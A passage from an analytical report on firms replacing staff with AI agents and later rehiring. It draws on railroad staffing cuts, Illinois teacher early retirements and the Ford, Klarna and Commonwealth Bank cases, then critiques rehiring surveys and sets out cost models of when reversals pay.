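The remaining staff took over much of their work. Employees and federal inspectors told GAO that conductors now regularly checked trains for faults such as cracked wheels before departure, a job mechanical staff used to do. Officials at the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, said conductors may have less training for this and find fewer problems. A union representative said one railroad had cut classroom training for new engineers and conductors from 18 weeks to 6. Inspectors in some places reported more defects such as broken wheels, which they attributed to postponed maintenance.

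Even so, the accident data don't show that safety got worse. Rates of train accidents and injuries rose and fell differently at each railroad from 2011 to 2021. The FRA found no statistically significant relationship between the number of accidents and when a railroad adopted the new strategy, though it did see short-term increases at some locations. Managers at one railroad said that derailments rose at first, then fell below their earlier level once employees got used to the changes.

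The railroads cite these figures as evidence that the changes had no effect on safety or improved it. The FRA calls the data inconclusive, which seems right. The figures don't isolate the effect of staff cuts from that of longer trains, new safety equipment or the pandemic. Longer trains also distort the usual measure, accidents per million train-miles. If a railroad moves the same freight in half as many trains and has the same number of derailments, its rate doubles even though derailments per ton of freight are unchanged. FRA officials also pointed out that a neglected part can take a long time to deteriorate enough to cause an accident.

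A large rise in accidents would probably have been visible after a decade of cuts, but a modest one could easily have gone unnoticed, as the extra failures did at the device company, even though it had far better data. Unions and railroads have opposing interests in whether staff cuts are found to be dangerous, so their accounts don't settle the question either.

The effect on service is easier to see. In 2021 Martin Oberman, chairman of the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads' rates and service, asked the railroads whether they planned to reverse their job cuts. By then they had cut another 12,382 jobs since the pandemic began, according to SMART Union's *STB chair to Class Is you have cut the workforce too deep*. By the spring of 2022, customers in many parts of the country were complaining about late or missing trains. Oberman called a hearing and, in the notice, blamed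 the loss of about 45,000 employees in six years, as quoted in testimony by TTD (2022), a federation of transport unions. Two weeks after the hearing, he told Congress that rail service was "unacceptably poor" and that farmers were struggling to get fertilizer for planting.

Oberman's explanation is plausible but not proven, since demand had collapsed in early 2020 and then surged, and the labour market was unusually tight. Officials at his agency told GAO that they couldn't say how far the new strategy had affected service, but they thought the drive for efficiency may have limited the railroads' ability to recover. An investment analyst explained at the hearing that a railroad can run smoothly with only as many crews as it needs on an ordinary day, but when a storm comes or crews are suddenly lost, trains back up across the network.

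Rehiring was slow. Railroads told GAO that they had trouble getting furloughed employees back and finding new ones. In May 2022 the Surface Transportation Board (2022) ordered all the large railroads to report on employment and service, and the four biggest in the United States to submit recovery plans that included hiring plans. The reporting was meant to last six months. In January 2024 the Surface Transportation Board (2024) found that service had improved, but it extended the employment reports to judge whether the recovery would last and asked the four railroads for their hiring and retention plans. Most of the reporting ended only with a decision in December 2024 (Surface Transportation Board, *Urgent Issues in Freight Rail Service*, 2024).

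The manufacturer's accounts department could run into the same problem. Three clerks and an AI agent may handle an ordinary month. But if the agent goes down in the last week of the year, or a large new supplier sends bills in an unfamiliar format, the firm has no spare staff, and the people who could have helped have found other jobs.

### Illinois teachers who retired early

Replacing experienced workers with beginners doesn't always lower quality. In the 1992–93 and 1993–94 school years, Illinois let teachers aged 50 or over buy up to five extra years of age and service towards their pensions if they retired at once. The state lost 10 percent of its teachers in two years. The median teacher who took the offer had 27 years of experience, and the typical replacement had less than three.

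Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim (2013), in *Early Retirement Incentives and Student Achievement*, compared schools where many teachers had at least 15 years' experience before an early retirement offer with schools where few did. The first group stood to lose more experienced teachers. Test scores in the two groups had moved in parallel before the offer. Earlier research had found that new teachers' pupils score 0.10 to 0.18 standard deviations lower than experienced teachers' pupils, so scores seemed likely to fall.

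In *Early Retirement Payoff*, an Education Next summary for general readers, Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim report that test scores rose by 0.01 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.04 in reading for each teacher who left. Only the reading gain was statistically significant, but the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a small average loss. The gains were, if anything, larger in schools with more disadvantaged pupils.

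Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim suspect that the weaker teachers took the early retirement offer, but they had no data on how good individual teachers were. By contrast, employers in the American Management Association's survey believed they lost star performers to early retirement. Both could be true, since a good engineer can retire from one firm and consult for another, while a teacher on a state pension may have fewer such opportunities.

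The nature of the work may also matter. A third-grade teacher runs a class with relatively little help from other teachers, so one departure disrupts few other people's jobs. The teachers left at the end of a school year, so nobody had to take over a class halfway through. Schools couldn't spread the retirees' pupils over the other teachers, and there is no sign that classes grew. Researchers disagree on whether teachers keep improving after their early years. If they don't, someone with two or three years' experience may already be nearly as good as someone with 27.

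Most research on teachers leaving is less encouraging than the Illinois result. Education Commission of the States' *Can early retirement policies help protect teachers and budgets* notes that turnover has generally harmed pupils' achievement, through disruption and the loss of institutional knowledge. The Illinois result is therefore best read as evidence about a generous, voluntary offer to people near retirement. That offer saved school districts about $550 million on salaries but cost the state pension fund about $643 million.

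### Unions and recalls

A stable, experienced workforce may not always make better products. Union members tend to stay in their jobs longer than other workers, yet *Labor Unions and Product Quality Failures* reports that unionized firms recall products more often. The study also compared firms where a union narrowly won a vote to represent the workers with firms where it narrowly lost. Quality was significantly worse after the narrow wins, and the union is the likely cause because firms on either side of such a close vote are probably much alike.

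The best-supported explanation in the study is that unionization raises a firm's costs and leaves less money for investments that affect quality. There is weaker evidence that unions lower morale or resist new technology. Unionized employees might also be more willing to report faults, which would lead to more recalls without making the products worse.

This doesn't contradict the evidence from the device factory, which came from comparing weeks on the same lines with much the same equipment. Experience improves people's work with the tools they have, but it doesn't make up for old machines. The finding is also a reason not to treat Decatur as an argument for unions in general. The tires there got worse when relations between the company and the union broke down, and the nonunion plant in Wilson made good tires throughout.

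### When replacement harmed quality

Replacing experienced workers lowered quality most clearly where slightly faulty work could still pass. A misplaced battery and a weakly bonded tire tread both got through, much as errors in the packaging supplier's bills do.

The harm was also greater where many people changed jobs at once. At the device factory, each resignation did more damage in the weeks after payday, when many workers resigned, than in weeks with fewer resignations. At Decatur, the worst period was when the plant was taking in both returning strikers and recruits. Illinois also lost many teachers in a short time, but each of them worked largely alone, and the schools could prepare over the summer.

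Relations with staff seem to matter independently of skill, although Decatur is the only strong evidence for that here. Spare capacity also seems to matter. The railroads' staff cuts caused no clear rise in accidents, but they probably made a bad year for service worse.

A firm that replaces clerks with an AI agent can easily meet all of these conditions. It may switch over a whole team on one date, check only that bills match their orders, announce the plan months ahead to people who will lose their jobs, and keep just enough staff for a normal week. It could avoid most of the conditions by moving one group of suppliers at a time to the agent and keeping the clerks until it has seen the results.

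The results will take a while because an AI agent's errors, like bad solder joints, can take a long time to surface. Moon and colleagues could detect the payday effect only because the company had recorded where and when workers built each device. The manufacturer could similarly record whether a clerk or the agent approved each payment, then compare both groups of payments with the warehouse's stock counts a year later. The share of bills paid on time in the first quarter would reveal little about these errors, just as passing a speed test revealed little about defects in Firestone's tires.

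## Employers that replaced staff with AI and hired again

Some employers have decided that AI wasn't doing the work well enough and have hired people for it again. The best-known examples are Ford, the Swedish payments company Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The three companies differ a good deal in what they cut and how much they restored.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. Bussewitz (2026) writes in the Associated Press article *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* that it is hard to know how common reversals are. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that sells employment tests, told Bussewitz that firms don't always publicize them. Shareholders may have liked the original cut, so managers would rather undo it quietly.

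### Ford's 350 engineers

In June 2026 Ford told reporters that it had hired about 350 veteran engineers over three years because its automated quality systems had not worked as well as it had hoped. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers* gives the fullest account. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and feeding it the company's design requirements would produce a high-quality product.

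Ford's design requirements recorded only part of what its engineers knew. A requirement might state how far a hose must sit from a hot part, while an engineer who has worked on four generations of a truck might also know which clip lets the hose slip after two winters. Quartz, citing the BBC, reports that many of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use what they knew.

Many of the 350 people whom headlines described as "rehired" by Ford were former employees, but others came from suppliers. Bussewitz writes that Ford "hired or promoted" the engineers, so some had never left. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, says that Ford had let go of the engineers who used to do the checks. Ford said it had paid too little attention to experienced people, which is not the same as dismissing them to make room for AI. The case is good evidence that the systems needed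 expert knowledge, but weaker evidence about layoffs attributed to AI.

Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*. By July 2025 Ford had issued 90 recalls in a single year, more than any carmaker ever had. Carmakers often recall vehicles years after designing them, so some of the defects probably predate the systems that Ford now blames.

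The veteran engineers now run compulsory weekly design reviews, in which they look for likely failures before a part reaches the factory. They also train younger colleagues and have reprogrammed the AI tools, which Ford still uses. One of the tools, used in 33 plants, checks hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line with smartphone cameras.

Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 J.D. Power Initial Quality Survey. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said falling warranty and recall costs were helping by "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". But the survey covers only the first three months of ownership. The faulty devices from the Chinese factory would mostly have done well in such a survey, because their defects took much longer to appear.

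Ford still recalls more vehicles than any other carmaker in America. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, says recalls are a lagging indicator and expects them to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones. He is probably right that they lag, so nobody will know for some years how effective the veterans' work has been.

### Klarna's customer service

Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) describes Klarna, a buy-now-pay-later company, as the poster child of replacing staff with AI. It reports that Klarna's headcount fell from 5,500 to 3,400 while the company declared that AI could do all the jobs humans do. Those numbers cover the whole company, not just customer service, and Klarna shrank largely by not replacing people who left, so a count of layoffs would have missed most of the reduction.

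In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had gone too far in relying on a customer service chatbot to cut costs, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Careerminds says that customer satisfaction had fallen sharply and complaints had increased, but it gives no figures, so it is unclear how bad the service had become, or whether it was worse for everyone or only for customers with unusual problems.

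Klarna's reversal seems to have been small. In November 2026, a year and a half after Siemiatkowski's admission, a Klarna spokesperson told Hong (*AI rebounding*, 2026) that the company had begun directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people and needed human agents "for complex, sensitive cases". Careerminds' statement that Klarna "started rehiring those roles" could lead readers to think that most of the 2,100 lost jobs had come back.

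### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia put a voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. The bot asked callers what they wanted and passed them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In late July the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

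Even if that number was right, it doesn't clearly account for 45 jobs. At ten minutes a call, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or the work of nine people on a 38-hour week. To free up 45 people, the average call would have to last more than 50 minutes. The bank may also have expected the bot to shorten the remaining calls, but it had at most two months of experience with the bot to base that estimate on.

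Nita Chhinzer, a management scholar at the University of Guelph, told Canadian HR Reporter (*Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?*, 2026) that companies are now cutting jobs because of savings they expect but have not yet seen. The bank's decision fits that description well.

FStech's *CommBank backtracks on plans to replace customer service roles with AI* reports that the phone staff's union called Commonwealth Bank's explanation for replacing staff "an outright lie". The union said that calls were rising, that the bank was offering overtime, and that team leaders had to answer phones. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank had to concede that calls had risen, according to the Augusta-Margaret River Times, which cites the Australian Financial Review.

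In August the bank withdrew the cuts. It said in a statement, also given to Information Age, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant. The statement doesn't mention the bot or the number of calls. The bank apologized, and HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reports that it let the 45 employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other work in the bank, and leaving.

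This mistake was much cheaper to fix than Ford's. The 45 employees hadn't left yet, so the bank had lost none of their knowledge, and the reversal took about a month. If the union had accepted the figures, the bank would probably have discovered the shortage only after they had taken other jobs.

The bank has continued to cut staff elsewhere. In 2026 it announced that it would cut 176 technology and engineering jobs (iTnews, *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*). Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) also describes cuts to the bank's technology staff, possibly the same ones. These cuts don't undo the reversal because they affect different jobs.

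### Replacements still in place

IBM's AskHR system answers employees' questions about matters such as leave and benefits. Illingworth reported in August 2026 that it answers 94 percent of questions without passing them to a person. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a few hundred human-resources staff. AskHR is therefore one of the clearer examples of AI substitution that has lasted.

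The 94 percent is a share of questions, which can be much larger than the share of work. Suppose staff ask 1,000 questions a month, of which 940 are simple and take three minutes each to answer, and the other 60 take 40 minutes each. The simple questions take 47 hours in total and the others take 40. A system that answers only the simple questions would handle 94 percent of the questions but about 54 percent of the work. The figure also includes questions answered incorrectly, so a wrong number of leave days would count as a success if the employee believed it.

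In February 2026 IBM also said that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for jobs that AI can supposedly do. This isn't a reversal if AskHR still handles the work it took over and the recruits do something else, though some commentators list it as one.

Salesforce, which makes business software, made a larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 interview that AI agents had let the company reduce its customer support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of those people to other jobs, so the drop of 4,000 includes people who weren't laid off. Benioff was speaking less than a year after Salesforce began selling the same kind of agent to its customers, too soon to tell whether the change would last. Like IBM, Salesforce sells AI to businesses, so he had a strong reason to describe the change as a success.

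The public hears about both reversals and successes from people who gain by publicizing them, such as unions when staff cuts fail and vendors when cuts succeed. Ford described its engineers to reporters the day before J.D. Power published its ranking. An ordinary firm that replaced four clerks has no reason to report the results.

### Surveys by companies that sell the remedy

Surveys can probably reach those ordinary firms. Several from 2025 and 2026 have striking results, and each comes from a company that earns money when employers worry about staffing. Careerminds helps dismissed employees find work and sells software for planning staff cuts. Robert Half, which summarizes its research in *The AI hiring paradox*, is a recruitment and staffing agency. Orgvue, whose survey TechIntelPro reports, sells workforce-planning software. SHL makes tests meant to measure what employers' staff can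 do.

| Survey | Who answered | Main finding on rehiring |
|---|---|---|
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past year | Of organizations with AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had refilled a quarter to half of the roles and 35.6% more than half |
| Robert Half, mid-2026 | US hiring managers | 32% of those whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI had restored the same or similar ones |
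| Orgvue, September 2025 | 300 US HR managers | 32% had rehired after AI-linked layoffs |
| SHL, June and July 2026 | 1,029 American and 1,007 British employed adults | 19.1% of the Americans and 13% of the British said that AI had replaced them and their employer had asked them back |

The Careerminds and Robert Half figures can't both be right about the same group of companies. Careerminds' figures mean that at least 68 percent of employers had refilled a quarter or more of the roles they cut, while Robert Half found that only 32 percent had restored any. HR professionals see the whole organization and hiring managers may know only their own department, which could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

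Careerminds also reports that half of the organizations rehired within six months and only 2.1 percent waited more than a year. But it surveyed people who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, which makes reversals look fast. Unless they had also made earlier cuts, these people could hardly have waited more than a year to rehire.

In Careerminds' data, bringing the roles back cost more than cutting them had saved for 30.9 percent of organizations, while 42.4 percent broke even and 26.7 percent came out ahead. Careerminds states in a heading that 75 percent of organizations found that the cuts cost more than they saved, which is roughly right only if breaking even counts as a loss.

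The same survey also had results that favored AI substitution, though they got less attention. Of the respondents, 21.4 percent said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, and another 66.1 percent said it had successfully replaced some of them. Only 12.3 percent said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. But 54.6 percent said the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected, which seems the more useful finding for a firm planning its budget.

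Accounts of Robert Half's results differ in which employers they count. Hong reports that 32 percent of hiring managers whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI later restored some. In its own article, Robert Half says that "3 in 10 employers" cut positions after adopting AI and later added them back, which sounds like three-tenths of all employers. If a fifth of organizations had cut jobs because of AI, 32 percent of them would be about 6 percent of all organizations.

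When managers explained why they restored the jobs, 40 percent said that the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, and 38 percent said that it needed more human oversight than they expected. These answers fit the research on tacit knowledge. However, 39 percent cited growing demand, which doesn't necessarily mean that they found anything wrong with the AI.

### Thirty million people

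SHL's figure of 19.1 percent is the most dramatic finding. Roughly 160 million Americans have jobs, so it would mean that AI had replaced about 30 million people whose employers then asked them back. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs over three and a half years. That count leaves out many layoffs, but it would not have missed 99 percent of 30 million replacements. American employers lay off or dismiss only about 20 million people a year for all reasons.

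The respondents can't fairly represent American workers on this question. SHL's contractor ran the survey online, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). Some people who take online surveys for a reward click "yes" without reading, and when an experience is rare, a few careless answers can easily outnumber the true ones. In a 2022 experiment, the Pew Research Center asked people in an opt-in online survey whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12 percent of those under 30 said yes.

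SHL's figure was also highest among workers aged 18 to 24, at 24 percent. This could reflect careless answers, though Careerminds found that AI-led cuts fell most heavily on entry-level jobs. Respondents may also have understood "replaced" loosely. Someone whose manager gave a report to a chatbot and later asked for the old version again might honestly answer yes.

It is also unclear whether anyone went back. SmarterArticles points out that SHL's question was about being asked to return, yet Canadian HR Reporter says SHL defines "AI rebounding" as employees going back to the same job. SHL found that 51 percent would want a substantial pay rise and only 8 percent would refuse to return on any terms. Beaumont, by contrast, told Bussewitz that many people don't want to go back to a company that laid them off. If respondents wrongly said that AI had replaced them, their views on returning are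 no more reliable than the count of how many were replaced.

### Forecasts that travel as findings

News articles often put these surveys next to forecasts of how many jobs will come back. The forecasts use different units, so they are less alike than they sound.

| Forecaster | What it expects | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, February 2026 | Half of the companies that blamed AI for cutting staff will rehire for similar work, under other job titles | 2027 |
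| Gartner, October 2026 | Employers will rehire 30% of the employees that AI replaced | 2029 |
| Forrester, late 2025 | Employers will quietly reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs | 2027 |

If the invoice manufacturer dismisses three of its six clerks and a year later takes one back as a "supplier disputes specialist", the company counts as having rehired in Gartner's first forecast, while in the second it has rehired a third of the people it replaced. So half of all companies could rehire even if nine in ten of the replaced employees never return.

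Gartner's second forecast applies only if employers don't overhaul how they plan their workforce, and Gartner offers a framework for doing that. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) describes its five steps. The forecast may still be a good one, but nobody has yet measured what it predicts. The two forecasts with a 2027 deadline are also hard to check. Gartner expects new job titles, and Forrester expects the jobs to return offshore or at much lower pay, so the old jobs may never reappear in job listings.

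*Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) repeats Forrester's other well-known number, that 55 percent of employers regret AI layoffs. It looks very much like a result from an earlier Orgvue survey, in April 2025, that Illingworth describes. In that survey, 39 percent of business leaders had made people redundant because of AI, and 55 percent of those leaders admitted that they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. If it is the same number, it covers about 21 percent of the leaders surveyed. Admitting to some wrong decisions is also milder than regretting the layoffs, since a manager might have let the wrong people go and still be glad to have cut jobs.

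### Rehiring in employment records

Personnel records avoid most of these problems. For *Layoff Boomerangs*, Visier, which sells software for analysing such records, used data from 142 large organizations with a combined 2.4 million employees. Visier found that employers eventually rehired about 5.3 percent of the people they had laid off.

The records run from 2018 to 2024 and count people who returned within 15 months, according to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*. They cover layoffs for any reason, so they mostly measure how often employers rehired people before AI was a common reason for layoffs. The rehiring rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but has recently risen. A Visier researcher said in Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) that it was hard to tell why.

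If employers rehired at the same rate after AI-attributed layoffs, about 11,000 of Goldman's 208,000 people would have gone back. At Gartner's 30 percent rate, about 62,000 would have. The actual number could be outside that range, but both estimates are far below 30 million.

Visier's 5.3 percent understates reversals in one respect, because it counts only people who returned to the same employer. It would miss the many Ford engineers who came from suppliers, as well as any job that a new hire, a contractor or an office in another country took over. Careerminds asked about roles instead of people, so its much higher figures could include all of these cases. No public data yet connect AI-attributed layoffs to later hiring for the same work, which a proper count would need.

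Visier's pay records help test both Gartner's forecast that rehiring will cost more and Forrester's that it will cost less. Employees who came back received a 5 percent raise, compared with 2 percent for colleagues who had stayed. Visier gives the example of 83,000 layoffs in the finance industry, with 7.5 percent of the people returning at an average salary of $100,000. The extra pay comes to about $19 million, which Visier calls a mistake to avoid. But the 83,000 salaries add up to $8.3 billion a year, so the extra pay is about 0.2 percent of the wage bill that the firms cut and won't decide whether a layoff made financial sense. Severance, lost output and mistakes made in the meantime could cost far more, and Visier doesn't include them in the $19 million.

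In these records, high performers had a 120 percent higher rehire rate than other employees, managers a 68 percent higher rate than non-managers, and people with 10 to 15 years at the firm a 42 percent higher rate than those with shorter or longer service. Employers may have discovered that they had dismissed people they needed, or they may simply have picked the best candidates from their former staff.

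Whether the same people return matters a great deal for how much knowledge a firm keeps. The returning employees in Visier's data were away for just under six months on average. A clerk who comes back after six months still knows that the packaging supplier bills for full pallets, and can probably find the warehouse supervisor's number. A new clerk has neither advantage, but a survey of refilled roles would count the two the same.

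## Which replacements are likely to be reversed

A manufacturer that replaces its invoice clerks with an AI agent can end up in one of four positions a few years later. The replacement may work, with the agent and the staff who oversee it costing less than the clerks did, even counting the agent's mistakes. The firm may bring back the same jobs in the same office on similar pay. It may bring back the work more cheaply, using a team abroad or a "supplier disputes specialist" on a lower grade. Or it may hire nobody and live with worse results, such as repeatedly paying for pallets that never arrived.

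Outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI replacement works or the firm is tolerating worse results, because in both cases headcount stays down and the AI agent stays in use. Two years of continued use is therefore weak evidence that an AI system does the job well, and a count of reversals misses some failures. How many it misses depends on when reversing a failed replacement is worth the money.

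### The reversal rule

Suppose a firm replaces a team with AI and saves $2.0 million a year in wages. The AI system and the people who oversee it cost $0.6 million a year, and the system's failures cost $0.5 million a year more than the old team's mistakes would have. The firm is $0.9 million a year better off and has no reason to reverse the replacement.

If the failures cost $1.8 million instead, the firm loses $0.4 million a year and the cut was a mistake. But to undo it, the firm must recruit people, train them and accept slower work while they learn. If that costs $1.5 million and managers spread it over three years, rebuilding the team costs $0.5 million a year. That is more than the loss it would end, so the firm keeps the AI system. Hiring again pays only if the loss is more than $0.5 million a year, as it would be if failures cost $2.5 million and the firm lost $1.1 million a year.

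The firm reverses only when

A + F − W > R ÷ T

Here A is the yearly cost of the AI system and its oversight, F is the yearly cost of its extra failures, and W is the yearly wages saved. R is the one-time cost of rebuilding the team, and T is the number of years over which managers spread that cost.

| Yearly cost of failures | Result of the replacement | Yearly share of rebuilding | What the firm does |
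|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5m | Gains $0.9m a year | $0.5m | Keeps the AI system, which works |
| $1.8m | Loses $0.4m a year | $0.5m | Keeps the AI system, though the cut was a mistake |
| $2.5m | Loses $1.1m a year | $0.5m | Hires people again |

With these figures, the replacement stops paying once failures pass $1.4 million, but the firm doesn't reverse it until they pass $1.9 million. Between those amounts, managers who know what the failures cost will still keep a system they wouldn't have bought had they known beforehand. Economists call this dependence on past choices hysteresis. Two firms with identical costs could operate for years, one with clerks and one with an agent, because only one of them made the cut.

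The width of that gap depends on the cost of rebuilding. Applied to the $2.0 million team, with the cost spread over three years, the turnover studies' estimates for replacing one employee give these thresholds:

| Cost of replacing each person | Cost of rebuilding the team | Firm reverses when failures exceed |
|---|---|---|
| One month's pay | $0.17m | $1.46m a year |
| Two months' pay | $0.33m | $1.51m a year |
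| One year's pay | $2.0m | $2.07m a year |
| Two years' pay | $4.0m | $2.73m a year |

If rebuilding a team costs as much as the highest estimate, even the firm that loses $1.1 million a year would not rehire, but at the lowest estimate firms would undo nearly every mistake they noticed. The estimates are based on people who left one at a time, while colleagues stayed to train the new hires. A firm that has dismissed a whole team has nobody left to do that training, so the lower estimates are probably too low for it. Commonwealth Bank's rebuilding cost was close to zero because the 45 employees it planned to replace had not yet left, so a small loss was enough to make it change course.

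The payback period matters just as much. Managers who want a rebuild to pay for itself within one year would wait until failures cost more than $2.9 million, while those who accept five years would rebuild at $1.7 million.

### Cheaper ways back

A firm whose failures cost $1.8 million could keep the agent, restore the old team, hire a cheaper team abroad, or bring back a few people for the hard cases and leave the rest to the agent. The last two rows below use invented but plausible figures.

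| Option | Wages | AI and oversight | Extra failures | Yearly share of set-up | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent alone | – | $0.6m | $1.8m | – | $2.4m |
| Restore the whole team | $2.0m | – | – | $0.5m | $2.5m |
| Hire a team abroad | $1.2m | – | $0.3m | $0.6m | $2.1m |
| Rehire a quarter of the team for hard cases | $0.5m | $0.6m | $0.6m | $0.1m | $1.8m |

Restoring the whole team is the worst of the four options, which fits Klarna's small reversal and Forrester's forecast that firms will rehire offshore or at lower pay. Firms that report a reversal usually have not restored the team they had before.

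The last row assumes that someone can recognise the hard cases in advance and route them to a person, and that assumption can easily fail. Without it, a quarter of the team can't prevent two-thirds of the failures. If the failures are scattered among ordinary-looking invoices, a quarter of the old team might catch only a quarter of them. Failures would then cost $1.35 million, bringing the total to about $2.6 million, more than any other option. The packaging supplier's bills look ordinary because they match their orders perfectly.

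All of this assumes that managers know what the failures cost, but in practice they act on the failures they can see. If the true cost is $2.5 million but managers see only a fifth of it, they will believe that the replacement saves $0.9 million a year, the same as in the case where it works. They would have to see about three-quarters of the true cost before they would rehire under the rule. Costs that fall on other people don't affect the decision either. A customer who spends an extra half-hour with a bad chatbot costs the firm nothing unless the customer leaves.

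### What the formal models add

Several recent papers offer theories of when firms will replace people with AI. They help explain the logic of the decision, but none includes measurements of real firms.

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive a condition much like the first half of the reversal rule. In their model, a cost-minimizing firm replaces an employee when the AI system is cheaper after accounting for risk, including unreliability, regulatory breaches and reputational damage. The model assumes that as capability increases, the cost of AI rises no faster than the cost of human skill.

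A workforce can shrink abruptly even when AI improves gradually. If 40 posts have the same wages and risks, the firm keeps all 40 people while an AI agent costs 1 percent more than a person, and replaces them all when it costs 1 percent less. If the risks differ, the firm replaces some people and keeps others. When the firm replaces everyone at once, it can't learn about problems from a small group first.

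*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market with 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside humans. A simulated firm dismisses someone when the wages it would save over 12 periods exceed the cost of firing. The reversal rule makes the same comparison in the other direction, weighing a one-time cost against a recurring saving over a fixed horizon. If AI costs 70 percent of a wage, the firm saves 3.6 times one period's wage over 12 periods, more than the firing cost of 2.0. At 90 percent it saves only 1.2, and dismissals stop.

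Yet employment falls more in the simulation when AI is expensive. When AI costs as much as a worker's wage, firms dismiss nobody, but 27.7 fewer people have work, compared with 12.2 fewer when it costs 70 percent of a wage. Cheaper AI makes firms expand, which creates openings for people too. At equal cost, firms stay small, and AI systems win many of the openings because they apply in every period and never hold out for better pay. Real firms buy AI as software instead of choosing it from a pool of job applicants, so this result may not carry over. If it does, firms will often substitute AI for people without dismissing anyone they could rehire, which will make reversals harder to carry out and to count.

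Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, study a cost that these calculations leave out. In their model, workers in a chain each see whether the person before them made an effort. The manager sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays bonuses if it does. Workers slack off when they see the previous person do so. Nobody wants to start that chain reaction, so the manager can motivate the early workers with small bonuses.

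An AI system works even if the person before it slacks off, so it breaks the chain. Suppose a three-person project succeeds 10, 20, 40 or 80 percent of the time when none, one, two or all three make an effort, and that effort costs each of them $1,000. The bonuses that keep everyone working are about $1,430 for the first person, $1,670 for the second and $2,500 for the third. If an AI system replaces the second, the first can slack off without the third noticing, so the first person's bonus has to rise to $2,500. The firm saves about $600 in bonuses on each successful project, or $480 per project on average, which is less than the $1,000 that the AI's own effort costs in the model. Replacing the last person instead saves about $1,140 on average, which is more than the AI's effort costs.

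In Cheng and colleagues' model, the firm never replaces the middle worker, and the last worker is most at risk. The firm does better to assign work to AI at random, for example on some projects or shifts, than to remove one position for good. This would also make the replacement easier to reverse, because people who still do the work part of the time are cheaper to bring back. The model covers only motivation. Its workers have no know-how to lose, and the AI does every task as well as they do, so the model probably understates what a firm loses when it removes someone whom others depend on.

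### Why competitors may cut too far on purpose

So far, firms have kept bad replacements because they misjudged the failures and then found it expensive to go back. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how firms can also cut too far even when they know the consequences.

In the model, several identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the difference between the wage and the cost of AI, but each additional task is harder to integrate. Dismissed workers also spend less, including on the firms' own products. A firm that automates keeps the whole saving but shares the lost sales equally with the other firms, so in a group of seven it bears only a seventh of the loss it causes.

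Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example with seven firms, AI that costs 30 percent of a wage, workers who spend half their income on the firms' products, and dismissed workers who recover 30 percent of their lost pay. With these illustrative values, their formulas imply that the firms' combined profit would be highest if each automated 35 percent of its tasks, but that each firm maximizes its own profit by automating 65 percent. The table shows how one firm's profit changes compared with no firm automating, as a share of its original wage bill.

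| | This firm automates 35% | This firm automates 65% |
|---|---|---|
| The other six automate 35% | +6.1% | +10.6% |
| The other six automate 65% | −2.9% | +1.6% |

Each firm is better off automating 65 percent of its tasks, whatever the others do. So all seven automate that much and gain 1.6 percent, when they could have gained 6.1 percent by all holding back. Agreeing to hold back doesn't help, because each firm would still gain by breaking the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that, of the six policies they examine, only a tax on each automated task removes the excess automation. With these numbers, the tax would be 30 percent of a wage.

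Better AI doesn't solve the problem in this model either. If an AI system produces more per task than a person, each firm also expects to take sales from its rivals by automating more. Because all firms do this, their gains cancel out and the excess automation grows.

Firms would not reverse cuts made for this reason, even if every manager regretted them, because a firm that rehired alone would go from a gain of 1.6 percent to a loss of 2.9 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also describe automation decisions as "substantially irreversible" because firms sink so much money into them. They assumed this and did not measure it, and Ford and Klarna are partial counterexamples.

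The size of the effect depends heavily on how much dismissed workers spend on their former employers' products. Half of their income is a reasonable guess for a whole economy but far too high for one industry. If invoice clerks spend 2 percent of their income on their employer's industry, the formulas give 70 percent automation when 69 percent would be best, which is a negligible difference. The effect also disappears if dismissed workers quickly find jobs that pay as well. So the model is better suited to showing what happens when most industries automate at once than to explaining any particular company's layoffs.

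### Six predictors

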